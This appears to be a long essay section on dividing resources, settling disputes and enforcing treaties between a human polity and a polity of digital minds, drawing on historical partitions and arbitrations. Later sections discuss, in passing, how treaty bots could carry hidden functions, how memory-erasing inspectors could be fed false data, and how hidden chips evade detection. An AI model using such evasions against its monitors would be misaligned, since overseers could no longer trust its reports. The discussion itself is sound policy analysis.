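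Accidents could also cause conflict. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, and the American Astronomical Society are worried about collisions, the effect of burning satellites on the atmosphere, and interference with telescopes. If digital citizens lived on the satellites, a collision could kill thousands of them, and each side would probably blame the other's traffic.

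### What space law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than a hundred states have joined, would determine the legal status of such a settlement. Under Article II, outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "is not subject to national appropriation" by claims of sovereignty, use or occupation, or any other means. A government can put a base on the Moon but cannot make the ground beneath it part of its territory.

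Under Article VIII, the state that has registered a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, and over any personnel on board, anywhere in space. Ships on the high seas are similarly subject to the law of their flag state. A digital citizen running on one of SpaceX's satellites would therefore live under American law as long as the satellite was on the American register, whether lawyers classed the citizen as personnel or as equipment.

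A digital polity with its own register could use the same rule to govern itself. Its citizens would live only inside registered objects, so it could apply its law to all its registered servers on the Moon without owning any land there. Human settlers would find this arrangement far more restrictive because they would want farms and streets.

However, only states and certain international organisations can keep such a register, and lawyers usually expect a state to have a defined territory. Because Article II prevents anyone from acquiring territory in space, a purely space-based polity might have trouble being recognised as a state. A small piece of ceded land on Earth could solve this, even if almost no citizens ran there. Buying satellites already in orbit would also be awkward, because the 1975 convention on registration allows only a state involved in the launch to register them.

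The treaty contains much less on how to share resources in space. The United States in 2015 and Luxembourg in 2017 passed laws that let companies own what they mine there, although nobody may own the site. If other states accept this reading of the treaty, resources go to whoever reaches them first.

Bostrom and Shulman expect existing territorial and property arrangements to fail because most future resources and populations, even counting only the solar system, will be in space. Existing borders divide the Earth, which intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A society that used even a small part of the rest could soon become far larger than one that stayed on Earth. Bostrom and Shulman want new agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty and reduce the risk of conflict over these resources. Any party can withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice, so a state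 with a strong lead in space would lose little by leaving.

The timing of a new agreement would also matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that latecomers must still lift everything out of Earth's gravity, while an industry already established in space need not. It also argues, more speculatively, that if settled star systems are easy to defend, whoever arrives first could hold them indefinitely. The two polities would therefore have to agree on shares before settlement began, when neither would know exactly what the shares were worth.

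### Equal, fixed and needs-based shares

The simplest rule for dividing a common supply of energy between the two polities gives every individual the same amount, but copying would again determine the outcome. The human share would shrink as the digital population grew, even though humans kept their own government. If the populations start equal and only the digital one grows, doubling every year, the human share after *t* years is 1/(1 + 2^*t*). After ten years it is 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

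Dividing energy by need helps humans for a while. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, so a human would need 120 times as much as a digital mind. At first nearly all the energy would go to humans. But 120 is only about seven doublings, so if the digital population doubles every year, dividing by need postpones the decline in the human share by about seven years.

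| Human share of the supply | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per head | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| By need, at 120 to 1 | 99% | 79% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Fixed half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If "need" instead means how much a being would benefit from more, super-beneficiaries could claim almost everything even before the digital population grew.

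Under a fixed share, each polity receives a set proportion of the resources and decides how many members will live on it. If the digital polity had half the energy supply and its population doubled every year, each member's energy would fall to about a thousandth of a human's after ten years. The copying would reduce only the digital polity's energy per member, so that polity would have a reason to limit it even without human inspectors.

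Rawls reached a similar conclusion about human societies in *The Law of Peoples*. He imagined two equally wealthy peoples. One lets its population grow, while the other's population levels off and that people becomes richer per head. He thought it would be unacceptable to tax the second people to help the first. A serious objection is that the newest copies would be poor because of decisions that others made before they existed. But this objection applies first to the digital government that allowed the copying, just as a human government answers for children born into poverty under its policies.

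Fixed shares can also be wasteful, since humans might leave much of their half unused while digital minds ran short. Letting humans sell the surplus would reduce the waste, and the proceeds could replace any basic income they lost through separation. A human government would have to stop its citizens from selling the share itself, or one indebted generation could deprive all later ones of that income.

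No principle determines how large the fixed shares should be, however, so the two governments would have to negotiate them. Giving each polity half sounds fair because there are two, but it would sound less fair to a billion digital citizens sharing with 10 million humans.

### Shares by bargaining strength

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out what two rational parties should agree on if each could refuse. His answer depends on what each gets if talks fail. If *h* and *d* are the values of a deal to the human and digital sides, and *h*₀ and *d*₀ are the values of having no deal, the solution is the feasible deal with the largest product:

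(*h* − *h*₀) × (*d* − *d*₀)

Suppose a grid produces 100 gigawatts when the two polities run it together. If they stop cooperating, humans can produce 30 gigawatts alone, digital minds can produce 10, and the other 60 are lost. If both sides value every gigawatt equally, Nash's formula gives each side what it could have produced alone plus half of those 60, so humans get 60 gigawatts and digital minds get 40. This split maximizes the product of the two sides' gains from cooperation, which is 30 × 30 = 900. A split of 70 to 30 would give only 40 × 20 = 800.

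Digital minds gain nothing just by copying themselves, because the formula does not include population. They do gain by becoming less dependent on humans. Suppose that some years later they have built their own power stations and could run 60 gigawatts alone, while humans, who have let their engineering skills lapse, could run only 5. Cooperation now adds 35 gigawatts. Each side gets what it could run alone plus half of that gain, or 17.5 gigawatts, so humans would get 22.5 and digital minds 77.5. If the parties renegotiate whenever their strengths change, the human share will fall as human strength declines.

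Shulman and Bostrom think dividing resources by bargaining power comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'" and offers no guidance to a stronger party that wants to help a weaker one. Nash's bargaining solution is more useful as a forecast, because an agreement that gives one side much less than it could get by refusing will probably not last, even if its principle is fair.

### A hundredth of one per cent

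Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They propose the third, which they think both sides could welcome.

For a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, the third policy is 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, if well-being rises in proportion to resources. Humans also lose little, because extra wealth benefits them less as they get richer. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, with the enormous wealth digital minds could create, ordinary people might find 0.01% of the total at least 90% as desirable as all of it.

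Each side therefore has reason to give up its chance of getting everything in return for a better chance of this compromise. People who are unsure which moral theory is right can accept the compromise as a hedge, and people who care only about their own side can accept it as insurance against losing everything.

Nash's formula suggests that humans could ask for more. Suppose humans value a share *x* of all resources at *x* to the power 0.0114, so that everything is worth 1 and a share of 0.01% is worth 0.9, which matches Shulman and Bostrom's lower figure. If the digital side values resources in proportion to their amount, and both sides would get nothing without a deal, the formula gives humans about 1.1%, more than a hundred times their share in the compromise. The result depends on the assumed curve, but 0.01% looks like either what humans would accept from a much stronger partner or a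 number chosen to make the point vivid.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest minimum shares for humans. They think a case can be made for giving every person at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and a weaker case for letting existing humanity control about 10% of the total. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, with around 100 billion stars in each. A quadrillionth of those stars is about a million per person. For 8 billion people, that adds up to about 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of the 0.01% in the compromise.

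Humanity's 0.01% quota would amount to a million galaxies. Even within the solar system, 0.01% of the Sun's output is more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Humans could keep the whole planet and all its sunlight and still be far below their quota.

The same percentage of the Earth would be a disaster for humans. About 8 billion people would share 15,000 square kilometres of land, roughly the size of East Timor, and live more than ten times as densely as the residents of Manila. The same percentage of the world's electricity in 2025 would have given each person about a third of a kilowatt-hour for the year, enough to run a kettle for ten minutes.

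The compromise works best when the two sides want different things. Bostrom and Shulman note that theories that count total well-being value it equally whenever and wherever it occurs, so any influence these theories get might mostly go into distant galaxies in the far future. Humans care a great deal about this planet in this century. A patient utilitarian therefore loses almost nothing in a deal that gives humans Earth and digital minds nearly everything else.

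Many digital minds, however, will not be patient utilitarians. An emulated accountant whose server is about to lose power needs electricity this week and would not be helped by the promise of a galaxy in a billion years. As long as nearly all usable energy is on Earth, humans and digital minds would compete for the same supply, and the compromise would offer little to divide. Until digital minds can live elsewhere, giving humans a fixed share of Earth's power that they can sell seems more workable than the 0.01% share.

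A treaty that gave humans Earth would have to cover sunlight as well as land. If digital minds surrounded the Sun with collectors inside Earth's orbit and took 1% of its light evenly in all directions, Earth would receive 1% less sunlight and its climate would cool. The treaty would need to guarantee a clear path for sunlight, much as some countries' property law protects the light reaching an old house's windows.

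### Water from a neighbour's rivers

Past partitions have often left one state dependent on rivers, canals or pipelines that another controls. The 1947 partition of British India separated some canals in Pakistani Punjab from the headworks in India that fed them. On 1 April 1948 officials in Indian Punjab stopped the water to these canals, and it did not flow again until the two governments reached an interim agreement about a month later.

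The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank helped to negotiate, divided whole rivers between India and Pakistan rather than sharing the water of each one. India received the three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones, which carry about 80% of the water. India kept limited rights on the western rivers, mainly to irrigate some land and to generate hydropower without storing much water.

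Pakistan also got time and money to end its dependence on the eastern rivers. For about ten years, India kept supplying water while Pakistan built dams and link canals to bring water from the western rivers. India paid £62 million towards the cost, and the World Bank and several friendly governments contributed much more. A settlement with a digital polity could copy this part of the treaty. Human utilities could guarantee power for a fixed number of years while the digital government built its own power stations and chip factories, partly at human expense.

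The treaty survived wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999, but the western rivers still reach Pakistan through territory that India controls. On 23 April 2025, a day after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced it was holding the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied involvement and said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war. The treaty has no clause that lets one side suspend it, but India's home minister said in June that it would never be restored. The suspension was still in force that December, when Pakistan's foreign minister accused India of abruptly changing the flow of the Chenab, one of the western rivers.

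India could not turn the rivers off, because its dams on them hold too little water. It could stop sharing data on river levels, flush its reservoirs without warning and start building larger works, but these would take years, which gives Pakistan time to respond. A digital polity on a human grid would have no such time, since an operator can cut its power in a fraction of a second by opening a circuit breaker. Batteries and spare generators would give it some time, so they would matter more to its safety than their output suggests.

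### Oil through a neighbour's pipeline

When South Sudan became independent in July 2011, it took about three-quarters of Sudan's oil production. The pipelines to the sea, the refineries and the port stayed in Sudan. The two governments had not agreed on a price for using them, and they also disputed parts of the border, including the Abyei region.

Sudan asked for fees of about $36 a barrel, and South Sudan offered less than $1. Late in 2011 Sudan began taking oil from the pipeline as payment. In January 2012 South Sudan's government accused Sudan of theft and shut down production, although oil supplied about 98% of its revenue. In April South Sudanese troops briefly seized Heglig, an oilfield on the Sudanese side, and the two countries came close to full-scale war. In September South Sudan agreed to pay fees of roughly $9 to $11 a barrel, plus $15 a barrel until it had paid about $3 billion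 to compensate Sudan for its lost income. Oil began to flow again in April 2013.

Each country needed the other, and both were poor enough to suffer badly from the shutdown. Nash's formula would have predicted a deal, since a working pipeline left much more to divide than an idle one. The two governments reached one only after more than a year and a border battle, because each believed the other would run out of money first. A digital polity that sold services to humans in return for power would be in a similar position, and either side could misjudge how long the other would hold out, even though each needed the other. The two populations should therefore settle the price of transit or power before independence, while a common government can still hold them to it.

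A treaty with a friendly neighbour does not protect a state against that neighbour's collapse. South Sudan still depended on Sudan's pipelines when civil war broke out in Sudan in 2023. Sudan's government wanted the oil to flow, but in February 2024 one of the two pipelines, which carried most of South Sudan's exports, ruptured in a combat zone where engineers could not safely repair it. Exports through it stopped for about a year, and many soldiers and civil servants in South Sudan went unpaid.

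Digital citizens might withstand such a failure better than South Sudan did, because they could pause until the power returned and lose only time, provided that someone kept their saved states safe. Humans could not pause, and if they had let digital workers run their grids and water systems, they might have to give in first in a long dispute over shared infrastructure.

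## Settling disputes and enforcing the settlement

Two governments that share a planet, and perhaps a power grid, will have disputes even if they draft their treaty carefully. Some would concern boundaries and sites, such as who may build near ice on the Moon, or which satellite should have moved before a collision. Others would concern shared power, networks and chip supplies. Human states have long had similar disputes and have ways of handling them. The Indus Waters Treaty, for instance, sends technical differences to a neutral expert and legal disputes to a court of arbitration.

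Shared systems would still cause trouble because the two sides might disagree about what had happened. If a substation fails and ten thousand digital citizens stop running, their government will ask whether someone sabotaged it. Bostrom and Shulman note that investigators can sometimes trace a cyberattack today. They are unsure whether tracing will become harder, but expect less stability if it does.

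Disputes over the treatment of digital minds in human territory would be new. Caviola's proposal would let humans keep "willing digital servants", minds that can fare well or badly but are content to be property and don't object to being switched off. The digital government might object on their behalf. A state may normally take up grievances abroad only for its own citizens, which these servants would not be, but governments have often claimed a duty to protect people they regard as kin. Sometimes they use this as an excuse, as Germany did in 1938 when it used the complaints of German speakers in Czechoslovakia to demand the borderlands where they lived. A digital state could make a similar claim about any server in a human city, and it might be right about how humans were treating the minds there.

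Some servants would also leave on their own. Caviola thinks minds with flexible preferences might gradually come to want autonomy through reflection, learning from others or small changes during copying.

### A runaway whose copy stays behind

Suppose a shipping firm in Rotterdam owns Mira, a digital mind that has contentedly scheduled its containers for six years. Mira sends a copy of herself to a server in the digital polity, and the copy asks for asylum while the original keeps working in Rotterdam.

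A digital worker who runs away from the firm that owns her is stolen property under human law but a refugee under digital law. She takes the firm's client list and her expensive training with her, and a rival could hire her the same week. Bostrom and Shulman think the law may have to restrict an AI's ability to sell the intellectual property it embodies, since otherwise companies would have little reason to pay for training.

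Returning the runaway would do the firm little good. It already has one Mira and could make another, so it would want her back mainly to keep her from competitors or to discourage other servants from running away. Deleting her would satisfy the firm equally well, but the digital polity would regard that as an execution. Money is the obvious remedy, because the firm has lost the exclusive use of her skills.

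The digital government may then ask about the Mira who stayed. She and her copy had the same memories and wishes when the copy was made, so the copy's reasons for leaving are strong evidence of what the original wanted that night. But by the time a court hears the case, the firm may have adjusted the original so that she sincerely tells the judges she loves Rotterdam.

An advocacy group might instead have copied a contented Mira without her knowledge, edited the copy to want freedom, and presented it as a refugee. Or the "refugee" might be a program with no mind, built by a competitor to steal the client list. To tell these cases apart, a court would need an unaltered version of Mira saved before the escape, and would have to order both sides not to alter or delete either copy.

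*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* argues that American law could allow the reversible suspension of a dangerous AI, with its state stored and its case reviewed regularly, even if that AI had the rights of a natural person. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. A court would have less reason to suspend a runaway scheduler who threatens nobody, so a saved copy and a ban on editing would probably be enough.

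### The fugitive slave laws

The United States Constitution once required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery in other states, even though the states had opposed laws on personhood. A 1793 statute let a slaveholder or his agent seize an alleged fugitive, bring the person before a judge or local magistrate, and obtain a certificate of removal based on oral testimony or an affidavit. The accused had no right to a jury.

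Several northern states passed laws against kidnapping that demanded better proof. In 1842 the Supreme Court struck down Pennsylvania's law, but its main opinion also indicated that states did not have to use their own officers to catch fugitives. Some states then prohibited their officers from helping.

Congress responded in 1850 with a harsher law. Federal commissioners heard the cases and received $10 for sending someone into slavery but $5 for releasing them. The accused could not testify. Marshals could order bystanders to join a pursuit, and anyone who hid a fugitive risked six months in prison and a $1,000 fine. In 1854 soldiers lined the streets of Boston as marshals took the fugitive Anthony Burns to a ship bound for Virginia. When South Carolina seceded in 1860, it complained at length in its declaration of causes that northern states would not return fugitives.

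A clause requiring the digital polity to return Mira would create a similar problem. Digital officials would have to seize someone who was a person under their own law, in front of citizens who might be copies of her. Human negotiators who insisted on such a clause would give the digital polity a reason to leave the treaty.

The comparison fails in two ways. A slaveholder whose captive escaped lost that person's labour, whereas the Rotterdam firm still has Mira at her desk. The free and slave states also shared a constitution, a Supreme Court and federal marshals. Two separate polities would share none of these, so escapes to Canada may be a better precedent. In 1833 Upper Canada refused to return Thornton and Lucie Blackburn, who had escaped slavery in Kentucky and then custody in Detroit, and American officials could not compel it to.

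Slaveholders also falsely claimed that the people they held were content, whereas a digital servant might really be content because someone designed it to be. Nobody could honestly doubt that Burns was a person, but a court might seriously doubt that Mira is one. These differences make it easier to agree on compensation but harder to establish whether anyone has been wronged.

A treaty need not require either side to return escaped minds. Each side would let a mind stay if it still wanted to after both governments had questioned it, and the host government would pay the former owner for the lost exclusivity. Digital envoys could also interview servants privately in human territory, much as consuls visit prisoners, and a servant who asked to go could leave without having to escape. This would end ownership only of servants who are no longer willing, and Caviola's scheme covers only willing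 ones, though owners would still say that it abolishes ownership.

### Arbitration step by step

Somebody would still have to judge whether Mira had left freely. States commonly use arbitration to settle disputes they cannot resolve by negotiation, as Eritrea and Ethiopia did over their border. Eritrea became independent of Ethiopia in 1993, and in 1998 the two went to war over the border. The fighting started around the small town of Badme and killed tens of thousands of soldiers.

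Settling a dispute between states begins with consent, because an international tribunal generally has no power over a state that has not accepted it. In December 2000, Eritrea and Ethiopia signed an agreement at Algiers that created a five-member commission and defined its task. According to the Eritrea-Ethiopia Boundary Commission's *Decision Regarding Delimitation of the Border*, the commission had to apply three colonial treaties and international law, and could not choose a line just because it seemed fair. Both governments promised in advance to treat the result as "final and binding".

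Ethiopia and Eritrea then each appointed two commissioners to judge the case, none of whom could be a national or permanent resident of the country appointing them. Those four chose a president. If either government had failed to appoint anyone, the UN Secretary-General would have done so, so neither could stop the case by doing nothing. Ethiopia challenged one of Eritrea's choices. The other four commissioners could not agree on the challenge and referred it to the Secretary-General, but the challenged commissioner resigned before any decision and Eritrea replaced him.

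Both sides filed written arguments simultaneously, replied to each other in two further rounds, and supplied original maps. The commission heard oral argument for twelve days in December 2001. It issued its unanimous award on 13 April 2002, sixteen months after the agreement, although the agreement's target had been a decision within six months of the first meeting.

Compliance, the last step, is the only one that a tribunal cannot carry out itself.

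### Three awards and what followed

Ethiopia and Eritrea both announced that they fully accepted the 2002 award on their boundary, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Boundary Commission*. But the Mail & Guardian reported that Ethiopia immediately claimed the award had given it the town of Badme, before the ruling was published. The commission had placed Badme in Eritrea. Once this became clear, Ethiopia questioned parts of the decision, and surveyors could mark only part of the boundary's eastern sector. After years of failed meetings, the commission fixed the rest of the boundary in November 2007 as a list of coordinates, without putting up pillars.

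Ethiopia kept Badme for years. Eritrea did not fully comply either. It refused to cooperate on a joint demarcation and rejected the commission's award of another area, Egela, to Ethiopia, according to Africa Confidential's *Abiy draws a line at Assab as Badme flares* (2026). A new Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, accepted the ruling in 2018 and made peace, but the peace did not last. The two countries cut diplomatic ties in October 2026, and by mid-November Ethiopian artillery was firing towards dwellings near Badme, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia-Eritrea Border Clashes Raise Fears of Regional War* (2026).

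In Abyei, a district between Sudan and what is now South Sudan, the judges first had to decide what the parties had agreed to. The parties' peace agreement defined Abyei as the area of nine chiefdoms of the Ngok Dinka people "transferred to Kordofan in 1905" (Kordofan was a northern province). The phrase could mean the land where the Ngok Dinka lived or the land that colonial officials had reassigned to Kordofan. A panel of experts chose the first reading, and Sudan's government said the panel had exceeded its mandate.

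In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Abyei Arbitration* (2009), the tribunal asked only whether the experts' reading was reasonable, not whether it was right. It found the reading reasonable but moved the eastern and western boundaries because the experts had not given adequate reasons for them. It also held that the new lines did not extinguish the grazing rights of the Misseriya, herders who bring their cattle through the district each year. A treaty that gave a digital polity "the servers of its citizens" would lead to the same kind of argument over whether the phrase meant particular buildings or wherever the citizens were running.

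*Abyei Arbitration* (Crook 2009) reports that both parties welcomed the award, which defined Abyei's boundaries. Abyei's residents were supposed to vote in 2011 on whether to belong to the north or the south, but the vote never took place, largely because the two sides disagreed about whether Misseriya herders counted as residents, a question the tribunal had not decided. Digital minds that run in a district for part of the year would raise the same question, and they could arrive in far greater numbers.

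United Nations peacekeepers have been in Abyei since 2011. The joint bodies meant to govern it stopped meeting in 2023, according to *Conflict update* by UNISFA, the peacekeeping force. Formal talks resumed in August 2026, but fighting around a market killed 124 people in September and drone strikes killed at least 30 in October, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). In November the Security Council extended the peacekeepers' mandate for another year, according to Alwihda Info's *Abyei : l'ONU prolonge l'UNISFA et durcit les exigences* (2026).

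Brčko, a town in northern Bosnia, turned out much better. It joins the two halves of Republika Srpska, Bosnia's Serb-run entity, but the Bosniak-Croat Federation also claimed it. The negotiators who ended the Bosnian war in 1995 could not settle the matter, so they left it to arbitration. In February 1997 the tribunal postponed its decision, created an international Supervisor for the town, and made the final decision depend on how the parties behaved in the meantime. According to the International Crisis Group's *Brcko What Bosnia Could Be*, the Serb authorities obstructed almost everything over the following year.

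The Brcko Arbitral Tribunal's *Brcko Final Award* (March 1999) made the whole pre-war municipality a self-governing district that both entities hold jointly, an arrangement known as a condominium. It left the timetable to the Supervisor, who could also settle any practical question the award had not covered. The tribunal kept the power to change the award if one entity seriously failed to comply, even by giving the district to the other. NATO troops were stationed nearby. The district got a joint police force and mixed schools. The Supervisor suspended his work in 2012.

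In Brčko, an official could give orders and had soldiers to back them, while the Badme commission could only set the border's coordinates. But Brčko was a small town in a country full of foreign troops. A human and a digital polity would have no outside force like NATO to enforce an award, and a much stronger party might ignore it.

### Who could be neutral

Eritrea and Ethiopia could rule out their own nationals as judges because they could choose people from other countries. If every human belongs to one polity and every digital mind to the other, the same rule would exclude everyone. Uploaded humans with family in both polities might be suitable judges, though each polity could suspect them of favouring the other.

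A more realistic panel would have two human members, two digital members, and a fifth whom those four chose together. The fifth would be the hardest to choose, since that person might decide every close case. One solution is to draw up a long list, let each side strike out a fixed number of names, and pick at random from the rest. The rules would also need to exclude digital judges who were copied from the same original as a party's lawyers or officials, because that is a closer tie than shared citizenship. Saving each digital judge's state on appointment would let both sides check later that nobody had altered the judge.

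Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI could act as a neutral arbiter of facts, which might make possible some treaties that now fail because nobody can agree what would count as a breach. Building an honest and objective AI may first require solving the alignment problem, which means getting an AI to have the aims its makers intend. Humans would then have to verify that it was honest and convince a public that could not check for itself. As a partial answer, Bostrom and Shulman propose a chain of trust in which each side relies on an authority it already trusts to verify an AI system, and both sides accept a finding if their separately verified systems agree. This could settle factual disputes, such as why a substation failed, but would do less to settle disputes about who is entitled to what, such as who ought to own the Moon's ice.

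The digital side's faster thinking would make proceedings unfair even with an impartial judge. In the Eritrean case, three months separated the first round of written arguments from the second. A lawyer running at a thousand times human speed would experience this as about 250 years. Page limits would stop the digital side from overwhelming its opponents with long filings, but it could still spend the equivalent of a decade thinking about each page. Humans could hire AI lawyers of their own, but they would need to be sure those lawyers were loyal.

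The facts could also change while the judges deliberated. In the sixteen months that the border case took, a digital population that doubled every year would grow to two and a half times its original size, and one that doubled every month would grow to more than 65,000 times its original size. A treaty would therefore need a standstill that began automatically when either side filed a complaint. It would also need a penalty for frivolous complaints, because otherwise humans could freeze their neighbour's growth whenever they liked.

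Bostrom and Shulman see a wider danger in the difference in speed between digital minds and humans. If wars, revolutions and seizures of property keep happening at their usual rate, but measured in digital time, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. At a thousand times human speed, a society that has one upheaval a century would have one every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year human life. They conclude that human security requires an extremely stable peace.

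### Treaty bots

Their most ambitious suggestion for such a peace is the treaty bot, an AI built to carry out and enforce an agreement between parties that do not trust each other. Because the bot could be copied exactly, it could keep the same commitment for as long as anyone ran it, whereas a human court's judges retire and their successors may think differently. It could also apply terms that call for judgement, such as a promise to treat servants decently, and act at digital speed. For many purposes it would need at least human-level intelligence.

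The difficulty is getting both sides to trust it. Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways to do this:

| Method | Why both sides might trust the bot | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The parties build it together, so that both can understand how it works | Each has watched the other's contribution | One party cannot detect a subtle flaw or hidden function that the other has put in |
| The less skilled party designs it, and the more skilled party inspects and accepts it | The party better able to hide something has not written it | The less skilled party cannot build a bot that is capable enough |

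Humans would probably soon be the less skilled party. Joint construction would then be risky for them, since a digital engineer could plant a weakness that no human reviewer would find. The second method looks safer, but the inspectors might notice an accidental weakness in the human design, say nothing, and exploit it ten years later. Bostrom and Shulman say only that the method reduces the risk of a hidden function, which is true, but an honest mistake by the designer could do as much damage.

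Both methods work best while the two sides' abilities are still close, which is a reason to build the bot early. But an early bot would soon be policing minds far more capable than itself. To upgrade it, the two sides would have to establish trust again, when the gap between their abilities is wider.

A bot would also enforce a bad treaty as faithfully as a good one. Bostrom and Shulman say that exact copies of a mind could preserve tyranny as well as minority rights, and they warn against making too many specific, permanent choices early. They are also more confident that AI would help enforce agreements than that it would help parties reach them. For example, a bot could hold the human share of a power grid at 60% for a century, but the two governments would first have to agree on that figure.

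A bot intelligent enough to judge whether servants are well treated might itself be a digital mind that matters morally. It could ask to stop working or seek asylum in the polity it was meant to police.

### An inspector that forgets

Enforcement depends on knowing what happens inside computers, and neither side would want the other's agents reading its files. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that would have full access to a machine, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of the visit. The inspector's code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked.

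This would suit the Rotterdam case well. An inspector could look through the shipping firm's servers, question Mira, and report only "breach" or "no breach". With only two possible answers, the report could leak very little of the firm's client list. But the inspector would have to report at a fixed time, since it could otherwise pass on extra information by reporting early or late.

Publishing the code doesn't show that the machine is running it. The firm controls the hardware and could feed the inspector false data or run an altered version that never finds a violation, so the two sides would have to secure the hardware together. A guilty verdict would also come without evidence, because the inspector would have forgotten it. If the accused disputed the verdict, nobody could show them why it was right. Using several inspectors from different makers would help, and the treaty could require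 a sealed copy of the evidence that only a court could open.

### Verifying hardware

Governments would need similar tools to monitor AI agreements with each other, and most practical research on verification has been for that purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how states use thousands of advanced chips. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

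The methods that rely on people could start soonest. Many of the devices for the technical methods do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested, and a determined state could probably circumvent these methods until researchers make substantial progress.

This order of readiness is a problem for a treaty with a digital polity, whose data centres might have no human staff to interview. Digital staff could inform on their employer, but if they were all copies of one loyal mind, perhaps none would. Humans would then depend mostly on the technical methods, which are the least ready.

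Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem into controlling chips that inspectors know about, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are manageable for now. An operator can cut the power to a known site, and only a few companies make the machines, memory and processors that advanced AI needs. That advantage would disappear once a digital polity had its own chip factories that humans could not inspect.

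Finding hidden chips is the weak point, and it gets harder as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Power use | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel |
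| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

They cite a test in which a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Their 10,000-chip limit rests on that one analysis, and they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect sites below the limit, while a state that actively concealed its chips might be able to hide larger ones.

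Research of this kind focuses mainly on the large computing projects that produce the most advanced AI. A breach involving digital minds could be far smaller. If each mind needed one H100, a hundred captives would fit in an ordinary-looking shipping container. With better software, thousands might fit. Verification might therefore work for a treaty that limited huge new data centres but fail for one that protected each individual mind. The digital side would care at least as much about the treaty protecting individual minds.

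### Finding a breach and punishing it

The breach at Badme was public for years, and no satellites were needed to establish who held the town. The Security Council's requests for compliance did not end the breach. Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but say they have not worked out what response should follow or what would make that response a deterrent.

Punishing digital offenders would be difficult. If a thousand copies of one mind plan a crime and one copy carries it out, a court must decide how many of them to punish. Bostrom and Shulman point out that minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal would not fear personal punishment, so sanctions might have to target the group's goals or whoever created its members. For example, the threat of a smaller share could deter a faction that wanted more computing power. But cutting electricity to the whole digital polity would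 also harm innocent citizens, and the poorest would probably stop running first.

Automatic enforcement would be faster than a court, but a false alarm could shut down a city of digital minds. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. With only two parties, this requirement would let the accused party veto its own punishment.

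The two polities could avoid the veto by agreeing on penalties in advance and leaving deposits with a custodian both accept. If judges found that the human government had hidden captive minds, its deposit would go to the digital polity without a further vote. If the digital government had broken a limit on copying, its deposit would go to the human polity in the same way. The custodian would need to hold something that both sides valued and neither could seize, such as chips or prepaid energy in several places. Even then, a deposit would deter only breaches worth less than the deposit to whoever committed them.

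## What happened when human populations were separated

Treaty bots and deposits would matter less if separation itself made two populations less likely to fight. Political scientists have debated since the 1990s whether it does so among humans. The debate arose from the breakup of Yugoslavia, when outside governments had to decide whether to hold Bosnia together or divide it.

### The fear that mixed settlement creates

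Chaim Kaufmann's *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (1996) makes the best-known case for dividing countries that are fighting such wars. He starts from the security dilemma, in which one group's efforts to protect itself look to its neighbours like preparations for attack. Suppose a Serb village is surrounded by Croat ones, and the police no longer protect anybody. The villagers arm themselves, and the Croats around them see a hostile garrison. Serbs elsewhere know the village cannot hold out for long, so they must strike early if they want to rescue it. This gives the Croats a reason to drive the villagers out first, and the two sides may end up fighting even if both want only safety.

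Kaufmann thinks that war makes this trap almost impossible to escape. Atrocities harden loyalties, and attackers can recognise ethnicity more easily than political opinion, so hardly anyone can stay neutral or change sides. A power-sharing government leaves villages mixed, so the fear remains. Moving each group into its own defensible territory removes the reasons to expel the other group or rescue one's own. Kaufmann at first thought these territories did not have to be sovereign states, but later argued that they did. In *When All Else Fails* (1998), he answered critics who blamed partition for the killing that often accompanies it. After examining the partitions of Ireland, India, Palestine and Cyprus, he attributed most of the violence to populations that were still mixed.

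Much of this could apply to digital minds. A hundred digital citizens on servers in a human city are as vulnerable as the villagers, since their neighbours could switch them off before help arrived. Humans whose water and electricity depend on digital operators are vulnerable too. If trust broke down, each side would have a reason to act first. But Kaufmann proposed separation to end wars that had already begun, whereas humans and digital minds would be separating to prevent one.

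### Four attempts to measure the effect

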